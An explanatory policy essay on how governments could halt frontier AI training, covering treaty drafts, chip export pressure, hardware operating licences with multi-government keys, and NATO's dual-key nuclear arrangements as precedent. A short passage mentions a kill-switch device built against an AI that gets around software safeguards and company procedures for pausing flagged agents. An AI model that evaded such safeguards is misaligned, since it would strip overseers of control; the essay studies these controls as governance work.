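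That last reading may well be what happens in practice. Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests need security clearance and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would have to accept its results. A government that distrusts American companies will probably not trust an American government laboratory much more.

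A network of institutes already exists. Nine countries and the European Union formed it in November 2024. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and France, but not China. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the network had dropped "safety" from its name and would focus on the science of measurement. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on tasks such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. An expert halt would need this kind of groundwork, but the network is still far from telling a company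 to stop a training run.

### The Secure Chips Agreement: pressure through supply

Belfield's proposal targets countries rather than individual training runs. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier AI and check whether countries followed them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for civilian nuclear power. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that did not comply, and could resume sales once it did. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

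National regulators would approve frontier runs and halt those that broke the rules. The agency would have no power to order a pause, and Belfield does not want it to hold AI back. Like the IAEA, it would have a duty both to promote the technology and to make it safe. Belfield writes that chips would go to countries "determined to be compliant", but does not say who would determine this or by what vote. The agency would help monitor compliance, but Belfield also says that the participating states can reassess a country, which suggests that they would make the final decision.

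This is a slow way to halt training. A country that loses access keeps the chips it already has and can finish any run under way. Belfield replies that nobody can usefully stockpile AI chips, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A government therefore has good reason to fear exclusion over several years, but exclusion would not stop a particular model that looked dangerous this month.

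The concentrated supply chain makes exclusion practical. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls, far more than for many steps in making AI chips. The key chip firms are all in the United States or allied countries, so a few allied governments could begin without other countries' agreement.

But the agreement would put the most pressure on the countries that matter least to frontier training. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips if it accepted verification.

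The United States could be just as hard to discipline. Its allies make chips and machines that American laboratories need, and could in principle withhold them. But one obstacle Belfield identifies is that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. The rules could then be enforced mainly against importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which might reasonably resent rules that the suppliers would never apply to themselves.

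Belfield expects the whole arrangement to take years or decades to build. The IAEA needed thirteen years to agree its model rules for inspections.

### The Pause Button: many controls and no single owner

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines quotas on chip production, a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, limits on how many chips can work together, and chips that stop after using up a licensed number of FLOP. They want several layers because each has a known weakness. For instance, a developer might split a large run into pieces that each stay under a chip's limit, but would still need to acquire the chips without alerting the registry.

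A national regulator or treaty body would issue licences, an alliance of chip-producing countries might coordinate production quotas, and a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set export rules. The paper does not say which body would prevail in a disagreement or how any of them would vote. The choice of host for the council would matter a great deal, since China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

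The licences come closest to a pause order. A chip stops when it has used up its allowance, and its owner must ask the authority for more. The authority may refuse because the owner broke a rule or because of "current risk levels". This works even if the chip has no internet connection. Approval could be automatic in normal times, and a pause would begin when somebody turned automatic approval off. A treaty would have to name the person or body with that power and say whether one government could act alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that a version using firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a well-funded opponent might tamper with it or forge licences.

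The trigger would be a compute threshold, which regulators could adjust when a model reaches a given score on ability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Experts would not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous, but some harmless models would be stopped too.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the body tracking chips might have no formal authority over sovereign states. It could then only warn national regulators and suppliers, leaving them to act.

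### Expert findings and political orders

Under the conditional treaty, experts judge when training has become too dangerous, while MIRI's draft leaves that judgment to a council of governments. Experts can interpret test results themselves, and a rival state may accept their verdict more readily if they have no stake in chip sales or elections. They are also less likely to bargain over a pause because they can't receive trade concessions, whereas a government on a council might vote to let a run continue in return for lower tariffs.

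Safety institutes, however, are independent of AI companies but not of governments, which can redirect them, as the members of the international network did about a year after founding it. An institute may soften the wording of an unwelcome finding if it expects to lose its budget over it.

A government might also ignore an expert order for defensible reasons. Tests cannot certify that a model is safe or easily prove that it is dangerous, so officials who want training to continue will usually find a scientist who reads the results differently. While the experts judge the model, the government has to consider what the country would lose by halting and whether a rival has really stopped too. Under the conditional treaty, it could defy the experts by doing nothing. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report AI incidents.

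*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss what to do. Separating these jobs protects the science from diplomatic bargaining, but it gives nobody a duty to act when the scientists raise an alarm.

A treaty could create that duty by letting an expert finding trigger a short pause, which would continue unless governments voted to end it. Emergency changes to the limits in MIRI's draft work similarly. Politicians could still overrule the experts, but they would have to do so openly instead of quietly failing to act. The host government would still have to be willing to enforce the pause, unless the chips themselves needed permission to keep running.

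| Design | Who may stop training | Vote required | Evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty | Each government, on its own territory | None to apply the ban; unstated for changing it | A system above 10^24 FLOP | National law, with reports to the UN Security Council |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Governments, after a finding by safety institutes | Unstated | Audits that find unacceptable risk | Each government's own enforcement |
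| Secure Chips Agreement | National regulators; exporting states can only withhold chips | Unstated | Failure to meet the agency's safeguards | Loss of future chip supplies |
| Compute Pause Button | A licensing authority, national or international | Unstated | FLOP above a limit, a broken rule or high current risk | Chips that stop, backed by export and production controls |

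## AI chips that need several governments' permission to run

Most of the treaty drafts rely on the host government to stop a training run. Chips that need an operating licence would reduce that dependence, because they would stop working if the governments holding the keys refused to renew the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that such licences would also make countries more willing to cooperate on safety standards, because each could be more confident that the others were complying.

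### How an operating licence works

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed operating licences for AI chips, partly to enforce export controls. A security module would let each chip work only while it held a current key from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as some software stops when a subscription lapses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor, with a scheme from the research organisation RAND that would cut an AI chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired.

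The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block controls something simple but essential, such as addition or the routing of data, and works through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a fresh challenge, a random number so long that it will almost certainly never recur.
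2. The chip's owner passes the challenge to the keyholders.
3. If the keyholders approve, they sign the challenge with a private key, which never leaves their control, and return the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

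Because each challenge is new, an owner cannot reuse an old licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so after a blackout a data centre would need new licences before it could do any work.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. Using so many makes the lock much harder to remove, because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the ones around them, rather than succeed just once.

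Petrie gives the example of a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need a new licence twice a day. That comes to two billion licences a day, so approval would have to be automatic in normal times, as it could be under the Compute Pause Button. Training would still legally need constant consent, even though nobody would be actively deciding whether to give it on an ordinary day.

Petrie deliberately does not specify who should hold the keys, and treats joint approval by several keyholders as an extension of the basic design. Governments could share control of a single signing key that works only when enough of them cooperate, or each block could check several governments' signatures separately. The second method would fix the list of keyholders for the life of the chip, because nobody can rewrite the public keys in its circuits.

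### Rules that governments can update together

A simple licence can only switch a chip on or off. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more selective mechanism, called a flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their three-part study, and the third part is Aarne and Petrie's paper on international security.

In a flexHEG, the AI chip sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which reads everything that passes in or out and can block it. These processors could enforce a compute threshold. Each would record the FLOP used to produce every intermediate result and pass that record on with the result, so the next processor could add its own. If an operation would take a model over the limit, the processor would block it. Governments could then halt large training runs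 while the same chips kept running existing models.

The governments would also need a way to change the limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the procedure in a few lines of code. The processor receives a proposed update and a set of signatures. It ignores any signer who is not on its list, counts each remaining signer once, and accepts the update when it has *k* valid signatures. Important changes could need more signatures than minor ones. An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, so any *k* governments could remove the others unless such changes needed everyone's consent.

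Owners might decline to install an update with stricter rules, so each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock unless its owner had installed a current one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that new rules should need the signature of every approving government, while a majority could extend the existing rules. With five governments, any one could block a change to the rules, but three would have to refuse an extension to stop the chips.

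This arrangement stops a single government from threatening to halt the whole industry to get its way, but it also lets the government least worried about AI block any tightening of the rules. After agreeing to a stricter limit, a majority could also secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a government might claim that some had been lost in transit. The other keyholders could then refuse to license the missing chips, if their signatures were required.

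### How many refusals stop the chips

The *blocking number* is the smallest number of refusals that stops the chips. If *r* of the *n* keyholders refuse, *n* − *r* are left to sign, and this is fewer than the required *k* only when *r* is at least *n* − *k* + 1. Aarne and Petrie put the votes needed to block an update at *n* − *k*, which is one too few because *k* governments would still be willing to sign.

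If the chips need signatures from four of five governments to keep running, the blocking number is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. One government can't stop the chips by refusing, because the other four can still sign. If two refuse, only three signatures are available, so any of the ten possible pairs of governments can impose a halt even if the other three object.

If a government loses its key or its officials stop answering, the effect is the same as if it had refused permission. The last column of the table shows how much easier a halt becomes when one of the five governments stops responding.

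| Signatures needed from five governments | Refusals that stop the chips | If one government falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | The chips stop |
| 4 | 2 | Any one of the other four can stop them |
| 3 | 3 | Any two of the other four can stop them |
| 2 | 4 | Any three of the other four can stop them |
| 1 | 5 | The other four must all refuse |

Aarne and Petrie suggest the rule in the bottom row, accepting a licence from any one of several major states, as a safeguard against abuse, since nobody could then lose the use of their chips unless all of those states agreed. But the rule would be almost useless for halting training, because a government that wanted training to continue could license its own companies.

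The four-of-five rule lets any two governments block renewal, which favors a government with allies among the five. If the five were the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan, China would have to persuade an American ally to join it in a halt, while the United States could ask any of three allies. China might reasonably demand a veto of its own. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on one, and note that states could hold different numbers of votes. Suppose the United States and China had two votes each and the others one, with six of the seven votes needed to renew. Two votes would still block renewal, so either power could stop the chips alone, and any two of the other three governments could stop them together.

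Keyholders could also refuse licences to a data centre that worried them and keep signing for the rest, because each licence answers a challenge from a particular chip. This makes a halt much less disruptive, but it also makes it easier to harass a commercial rival. A treaty could reduce that temptation by requiring a keyholder to refuse either all large training clusters, including those in its own country, or none.

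### How long a refusal takes to work

A refusal to renew a chip's licence has no effect until the current licence runs out. If a chip renews its 30-day licence in the morning and the governments refuse further renewals that afternoon, it can run for nearly 30 more days. A refusal at a random point in the licence period would take effect after 15 days on average, but governments should plan for the full 30, because a developer who expected a refusal would renew just before it.

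For a licensed cluster with the capacity of Colossus 2, which could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in about ten days, the delays would be:

| Licence length | Longest delay | Average delay | Most training possible after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | A tenth of a Grok 4 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | Seven tenths of a Grok 4 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | Three Grok 4s |
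| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | Nine Grok 4s |

A three-month licence would be too long to stop a run already under way on such a cluster, though it might be short enough to enforce a lasting ban. Under the four-of-five rule, renewals stop only when a second government refuses, so any chip that renews while the first is looking for a partner gets another full term.

If the chips in a cluster had 30-day licences that expired on different days, the cluster would lose about a thirtieth of its chips each day once renewals stopped. The developer could reorganise the training run to use the remaining chips, with some delay. If all the licences expired at the same time, the whole cluster would stop at once.

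Governments could limit the amount of work a chip does instead of the number of days it runs. This would cap how much computing an operator can do after they refuse further permission, but not when the operator does it. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could leave chips idle to save up running time, and suggest requiring reports on chip use. A secure clock inside the device would avoid the problem, and a treaty might require both kinds of limit as a precaution.

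With very short licences, any break in communications longer than the licence term would shut down even a compliant data centre. Petrie suggests a term of several days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite or carry licences in on a storage device. Petrie's design also has to send about 10 kilobytes of challenges out of the building, which may worry the operators of secret or isolated sites. A flexHEG that relied on its own clock could instead receive licences through a link that carries data only inwards.

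### Refusing to renew and ordering a stop

Petrie and colleagues describe refusing to renew a chip's licence as the only reliable remote off switch. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it, so they could block a command to switch off, but they cannot produce a valid licence themselves.

However, a stop command is much faster, and it works well when the owner wants the machines to stop. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a device that disables or slows an AI system's chips when a trusted outside monitor signals it. The device guards against an AI that gets around software safeguards, not a government that refuses to cooperate. AI companies are also building faster emergency procedures. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an AI agent, staff must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false,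 according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Governments could combine the two methods by ordering a data centre to shut down at once and refusing to renew its licences. The order would give a cooperative operator time to save its work, and the expiry of the licences would limit what an operator could do if it ignored the order.

A lost stop command leaves the chips running, whereas a lost licence makes them stop. Under the four-of-five rule, permanently losing any two keys would make every chip useless for good, so governments would have to keep secure backups in several places. A thief would need to steal four keys, not just two, to issue a licence.

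*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because it disrupts other work on the same machines and many threats do not call for it. It instead proposes hardware that slows AI work only when necessary. FlexHEG's designers similarly propose that chips keep a permanent set of basic rights after a licence expires. A locked chip might still work in a small cluster, or run a model that governments had approved in advance. Hospitals and banks could then keep their AI services during a halt to training.

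Permanent rights would make a veto much easier to accept, but they would be difficult to design well. If the rights turned out to contain a loophole, governments couldn't force owners to install a correction, and a model approved as safe today might look dangerous in two years. Aarne and Petrie consider such rights too challenging for the first versions of the technology, so an early lock would probably be fairly crude.

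### What exists so far

Nobody has built a prototype of a chip that needs several governments' joint approval to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places such joint control in its least mature category, "speculative", and lists basic open questions, including how to manage the keys and what to do when a signatory does not respond. It rates off switches built into chips one step higher, as plausible but in need of research. Petrie's security blocks have been designed but not built.

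Several of the components such a chip would need already exist. The H100 has cryptographic keys fused into it at the factory, checks the manufacturer's signature on its basic software when it starts, and can prove to an outsider how it is configured. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest American security rating for such hardware, but these protect small cryptographic processors that give off far less heat than an AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) reported that work had begun on a demonstration device made from ordinary components for under $5,000 a unit. The device was meant to give other researchers a starting point, not to meet the full security requirements.

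Petrie and Aarne outline a programme to develop a working flexHEG compatible with leading chips for $10 million to $100 million, which would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. They guess that buyers would tolerate paying 1–2% more for their hardware in normal circumstances, 5% more if regulations required it, and 20% more if political leaders were strongly committed. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, at the 2025 price of roughly $30,000 each, 5% would be about $150 million.

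Time is the more serious constraint. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier work. If manufacturers started now, the locks would therefore cover frontier training in 3.7 to 7.9 years, some time between mid-2030 and late 2034. Large-scale deployment by 2027, the hope expressed in the flexHEG study, is no longer possible with built-in hardware.

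A faster route would be to add parts to existing machines or change the chips' firmware. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if this proved straightforward, but the result would be less secure. Changing the firmware is probably the best option in an emergency, since it could at least control companies willing to obey their own government. The chip designers would have to help, because the chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

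### Chips that have no lock

Even a perfect lock would not control chips sold before it existed. Aarne and Petrie propose that governments take a census of existing AI chips, register them, and recall some to fit the mechanism. They think a census could find most of the chips fairly easily because a few multinational companies own the great majority, but they accept that it could not rule out a secret government data centre.

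The estimate that old chips would lose importance within about four years also assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing quickly. If a treaty limited the production of new chips, as some proposals for a halt would, the old ones would matter for longer. Governments would then have to rely on inspectors for most of the period in which they wanted to use the locks instead.

A country that can produce its own AI chips, as China can, could also leave the system gradually by making them without the lock, and other governments could not prevent this by withholding their signatures. Aarne and Petrie point out that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and suggest that governments could deliberately keep production divided so that no country could leave alone. China would then have to give up the independence it is spending heavily to acquire.

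During the switch to locked chips, the countries buying the most new chips would be the easiest to stop. The United States would probably be in this position, because its companies would fill their data centres with locked chips while a rival kept using unlocked chips that were older or made at home. The United States could therefore reasonably insist on inspections of unlocked chips before it agreed to lock its own.

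### Whether rivals could trust the same lock

Chinese and allied governments already object to chips that Washington might be able to switch off. Under a shared system, each side would have to be convinced that the lock contained no secret controls. Concealed weaknesses are a realistic concern, and Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

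One proposed way to build trust is to publish an existing design and have experts from each side question every choice in it. The guarantee processor could use open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Another is to design the system together, which would take longer but would make a suspicious feature harder to introduce, because whoever proposed it would have to justify it to the other side's engineers. Joint design may be necessary for the enclosure, because experts have less reliable methods for proving that a physical barrier is secure than for checking a processor's logic.

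The third is for each bloc to design and make its own guarantee processor, and for every device to contain both. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could evade the rules through a secret control in its own processor. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the cost of security might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But one bloc could still switch off the other's chips if a hidden flaw let it trigger a disagreement. Making the processors independently is therefore better at enforcing a halt than at protecting each bloc's right to keep its chips running.

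Making a lock harder to remove can also make it harder to inspect. Petrie's security blocks are difficult to remove because they are spread throughout the chip, but foreign inspectors would need access to much of a company's secret design to check that the blocks were there and did nothing else. A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit, but it depends on a single enclosure to keep attackers out.

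Inspectors would have to check the factory as well as the design. Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each bloc in the plants, having someone other than the manufacturer test the processors, and assigning finished devices to customers at random. Inspectors would also examine perhaps one device in a thousand thoroughly. If a factory produced *m* compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*m*. This is about 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99% for 5,000. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so sampling should work well against cheating on that scale, as long as the examination can recognise a compromised device.

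Tampering after delivery is harder to rule out. Petrie mainly aims to prevent a well-funded private group from using more than 10,000 chips without authorisation. Stopping a determined state that has the chips is a more ambitious goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the system need not be unbreakable, provided that inspectors would notice an attempt to break it, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That standard is sensible for a large cluster in a known location, but it offers little protection once a state has expelled the inspectors.

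The worst case is a state that secretly unlocks its own chips and then refuses to renew everyone else's. Requiring more than one state to block a renewal helps, because the cheat would need an accomplice to stop the others. But the others would still be bound by rules that the cheat had escaped. Aarne and Petrie examine the incentives with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the side that cheats first would otherwise win with probability *p*, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, which is more than 1 only if *p* is above about 74%.

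The numbers are guesses, but the model shows how locks could make an agreement less stable. If the chips only report what they are doing, the honest side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps *p* close to a half. If the chips enforce the limits, the honest side must first obtain signatures or break its own locks while the cheat's lead grows. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, as long as the checks were quick and reliable. A government that accepted enforced limits would therefore want an agreed procedure for releasing its chips if a rival cheated, and the rival would want assurance that a false accusation could not trigger it.

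## Dual-key nuclear weapons in NATO

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted sixty American-built nuclear missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A missile could be fired only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. Writers on AI chips often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, describes a "start switch" for AI training, under which chips would run a job only after every party had signed it. It cites the permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, as the precedent.

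In NATO, dual keys divided control of a nuclear weapon between two governments. A few years later, the United States feared that too much control had passed to its allies, so it added coded locks and kept the codes. A jointly held off switch for AI would need the technology of the coded locks, with control divided as it was under the dual keys.

### Thor: a British key and an American key

The United States offered Britain its Thor missiles partly to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, according to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000). A Thor could fly 1,500 miles and carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American plan to crew the launch sites with US servicemen was awkward for the British government at home, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. An American law, the McMahon Act, also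 required the warheads to stay under American control. The two governments therefore agreed that the Royal Air Force (RAF) would operate the missiles and American officers would look after the warheads.

Their agreement of February 1958 made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". The British government wanted something more visible than a promise, because the Labour opposition was attacking it for having too little control over American nuclear forces in Britain. At one stage it asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. The two sides then worked out the dual-key procedure:

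1. Each government sent its own order. The American order went through the US Air Force to its officers at the launch site, and the British order went through RAF Bomber Command to the missile crews.
2. The RAF crew checked the target data, raised the missile and fuelled it. The whole launch took about 15 minutes, and the crew could pause it with eight minutes or two minutes left.
3. When authenticated launch codes had arrived, the British officer's key started the launch and the American officer's key armed the warhead.

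The British key was needed to launch the missile, and the American key was needed to arm its warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike by doing nothing, without having to give a reason.

The equipment was less reliable than the procedure. In 1960 an RAF launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile, and engineers had to fix the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways round the two keys was "a game we all played". The British veto was more secure than the American one because British personnel surrounded the missiles. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles without American consent, but almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in each launch.

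The wish for speed also weakened American control. The original plan was to store the warheads separately and fit them only in a crisis, which would have taken 57 hours from a central store or 24 hours from the main bases. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Under a decision made in May 1960, the warheads were kept on the missiles, ready to fire in 15 minutes. This left the American key as the only real barrier between an ally and a working nuclear weapon. According to a memorandum to the US secretary of state, if holding one key amounted to exclusive custody of the warhead, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

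The keys controlled only the last step before a launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, readied 59 of the 60 Thors to fire at 15 minutes' notice, apparently without consulting the Americans. US officers at the bases would have known, but Twigge and Scott cite a finding that no available record shows that senior officials in Washington knew. Britain retired the missiles in 1963 because they were expensive and too vulnerable to survive a Soviet first strike.

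### Jupiter: a veto over launch, but not over withdrawal

The United States placed 30 Jupiters, a similar missile, in Italy and 15 in Turkey. It had offered missiles more widely, but most NATO allies refused them for fear of provoking the Soviet Union or their own voters, according to Bernstein in *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Turkey owned its missiles and the United States owned the warheads. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers worried that someone might fire the Turkish Jupiters without authorization.

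The crisis ended with a secret deal in which the United States agreed to remove the Jupiters. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a private group that publishes declassified records, the US Air Force began dismantling them in April 1963. Turkey could have refused to launch its missiles, but that power gave it no part in the US-Soviet deal to remove them.

### Why the United States added coded locks

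American politicians had begun to doubt the two-key system before the Cuban crisis. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee responsible for nuclear weapons, inspected NATO bases in Europe. At a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled finding "just a token custody on our part". He worried about spies and saboteurs, and feared that rebel officers in an unstable allied country might seize the weapons. Ramey, then on the committee's staff, had already argued in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the system gave the United States joint custody at most. Defence officials had told Congress in 1958 that they would keep the warheads separate from the missiles.

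Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for better locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for such a lock in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The lock could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political need for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis, or keep a weapon useless after a foreign power had seized it. Wiesner expected the available equipment to protect against deranged individuals and deter unauthorised use by troops. The equipment could not make a seized weapon permanently useless, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

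The proposed lock for bombs and longer-range missiles was an electromechanical device that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some other weapons would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. In June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered weapons assigned to both American and allied forces in NATO. The programme was expected to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964, which was too late for the Thors, and they never had coded locks.

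The codes could be held at any level of the American chain of command, from a distant headquarters to the US officer guarding the weapon. Keeping them at a headquarters gave tighter control but made the weapons depend on communications. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned the committee that a nuclear explosion could destroy the headquarters holding the codes and leave American troops with useless weapons. The inspectors had found one base relying on ordinary commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Wiesner's solution was to release the codes to officers in the field if circumstances demanded it. That would make the weapons as ready as before but bring back much of the original risk.

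The locks reduced joint control over NATO's nuclear weapons, since no ally was to hold the codes. An ally could still refuse to fire a missile or fly an aircraft, but using the American warhead on its own would be much harder.

### The Multilateral Force

Tighter American control did not give some allies the greater say they wanted. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, found that Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece were fairly content without a share in nuclear weapons, while some West German officials wanted a NATO or European force. American leaders hoped to give West Germany a respectable part in nuclear defence without giving it nuclear weapons of its own.

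The Multilateral Force was a proposed fleet of surface warships carrying nuclear missiles. Several NATO countries would own the ships jointly and staff them with crews of mixed nationality, which would make it hard for any one country to seize a ship. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* reported a plan for 20 ships armed with Polaris missiles. Secretary of State Christian Herter had suggested the idea in 1960, and Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on the Proposed Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force*, appointed the diplomat Livingston Merchant to lead the negotiations.

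The hardest question was who could order the fleet to fire. Merchant told Kennedy in February 1963 that the United States did not yet need to give up its veto and could insist on unanimity, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Eight countries later joined the working group on the force, so a unanimity rule would have given each of them a veto. This would have helped prevent an accidental war, but it would have weakened deterrence because the Soviet Union might hope that at least one of the eight would refuse to fire.

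According to the Federation of American Scientists, the plan by June 1964 was for a launch to need approval from an agreed number of members, which had to include the United States. If that number had been five of eight, the United States could still have blocked a launch alone, but the other seven members would have lost their individual vetoes, and it would have taken four of them to block one.

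Some Europeans hoped that the American veto would eventually end as well. President Johnson's instructions in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) made that unlikely. Any charter had to require American consent to firing. The United States would reconsider only if the major European nations formed a full political union with a central authority able to decide on nuclear war. Even then, changing the charter would need every member's approval, so the United States could block the removal of its veto.

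France opposed the force from the start, and the Labour government elected in Britain in October 1964 preferred not to join. In talks with American officials, the British defence secretary, Denis Healey, said the force would be only a fraction of total American capacity. His colleague Patrick Gordon Walker added that sharing the crews of one group of American missiles would not give control over the rest. Britain offered an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, but the allies approved neither plan in 1965. Johnson had told his officials not to press anyone for a binding agreement.

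French and British opposition might have been enough to end the project whatever the voting rule. But the American veto also made the fleet unattractive to a country that wanted real control, because that country would help pay for and crew ships it could not use without Washington's agreement. By 1966 Johnson's planners were assuming that there would be no jointly crewed submarines or surface fleet, and his senior advisers agreed to concentrate on nuclear consultation, as the Office of the Historian's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* records.

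NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, and defence ministers from seven countries attended its first meeting the following April. West Germany had a permanent seat. In 1968 President Johnson also approved separate arrangements for consulting the West German government about the use of nuclear weapons. The allies now took part in regular discussions, but the United States still decided whether to release its weapons.

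### Who can prevent a strike today

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry. NATO says the United States has "absolute control and custody" of them, and allies contribute the aircraft voluntarily. If NATO decided to use one and the US president approved, the host country's pilots would deliver it, according to *NATO Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

| Stage | What happens | Who can prevent use |
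|---|---|---|
| Storage | American personnel keep the bombs at bases in allied countries | The United States, by keeping them locked away |
| Consultation | Allies discuss the decision in the Nuclear Planning Group | Any member can object, but NATO publishes no voting rule that would bind the US president |
| Release | The US president approves the use of the bomb | The US president |
| Delivery | The host country's pilots fly it to the target | The host government, by refusing to send its aircraft |

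All NATO allies except France belong to the Nuclear Planning Group. NATO says both that allies keep political control of its nuclear deterrence and that American control is absolute. Both claims are true in a sense, because the allies set policy together but none except the United States can release an American bomb.

The host country's veto covers only its own aircraft. *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023* (2023) notes that American aircraft can also carry the newest bomb, the B61-12. If Germany refused to take part, for example, German pilots would stay on the ground, but an American pilot might still fly from elsewhere. The US president, by contrast, can prevent the use of any of the bombs.

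Talks in 2026 about extending nuclear sharing raised the possibility that more countries might host aircraft able to carry the bombs, but Washington would keep sole authority over them, according to a press report quoted in the newsletter walberque.

### How far the comparison goes

An operating licence that two governments must sign would work much like the two keys of the Thor missile, since either government could block operation. Britain and the United States accepted this arrangement for some of their most powerful weapons, and Britain asked for physical control because a written promise was not enough.

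Neither Britain nor the United States gave the other a key to weapons that it owned outright and kept at home. The British key applied to American warheads on British soil, and the American key applied to the British-operated Thor missiles that carried them. Each government could accept a foreign veto because most of its nuclear forces were outside the arrangement. In October 1962 the United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads, including shared ones, that could strike the Soviet Union, roughly eighty times the number on the Thors. Britain had its own bomber force, and its defence minister justified retiring Thor partly by saying that it was not part of the country's independent deterrent.

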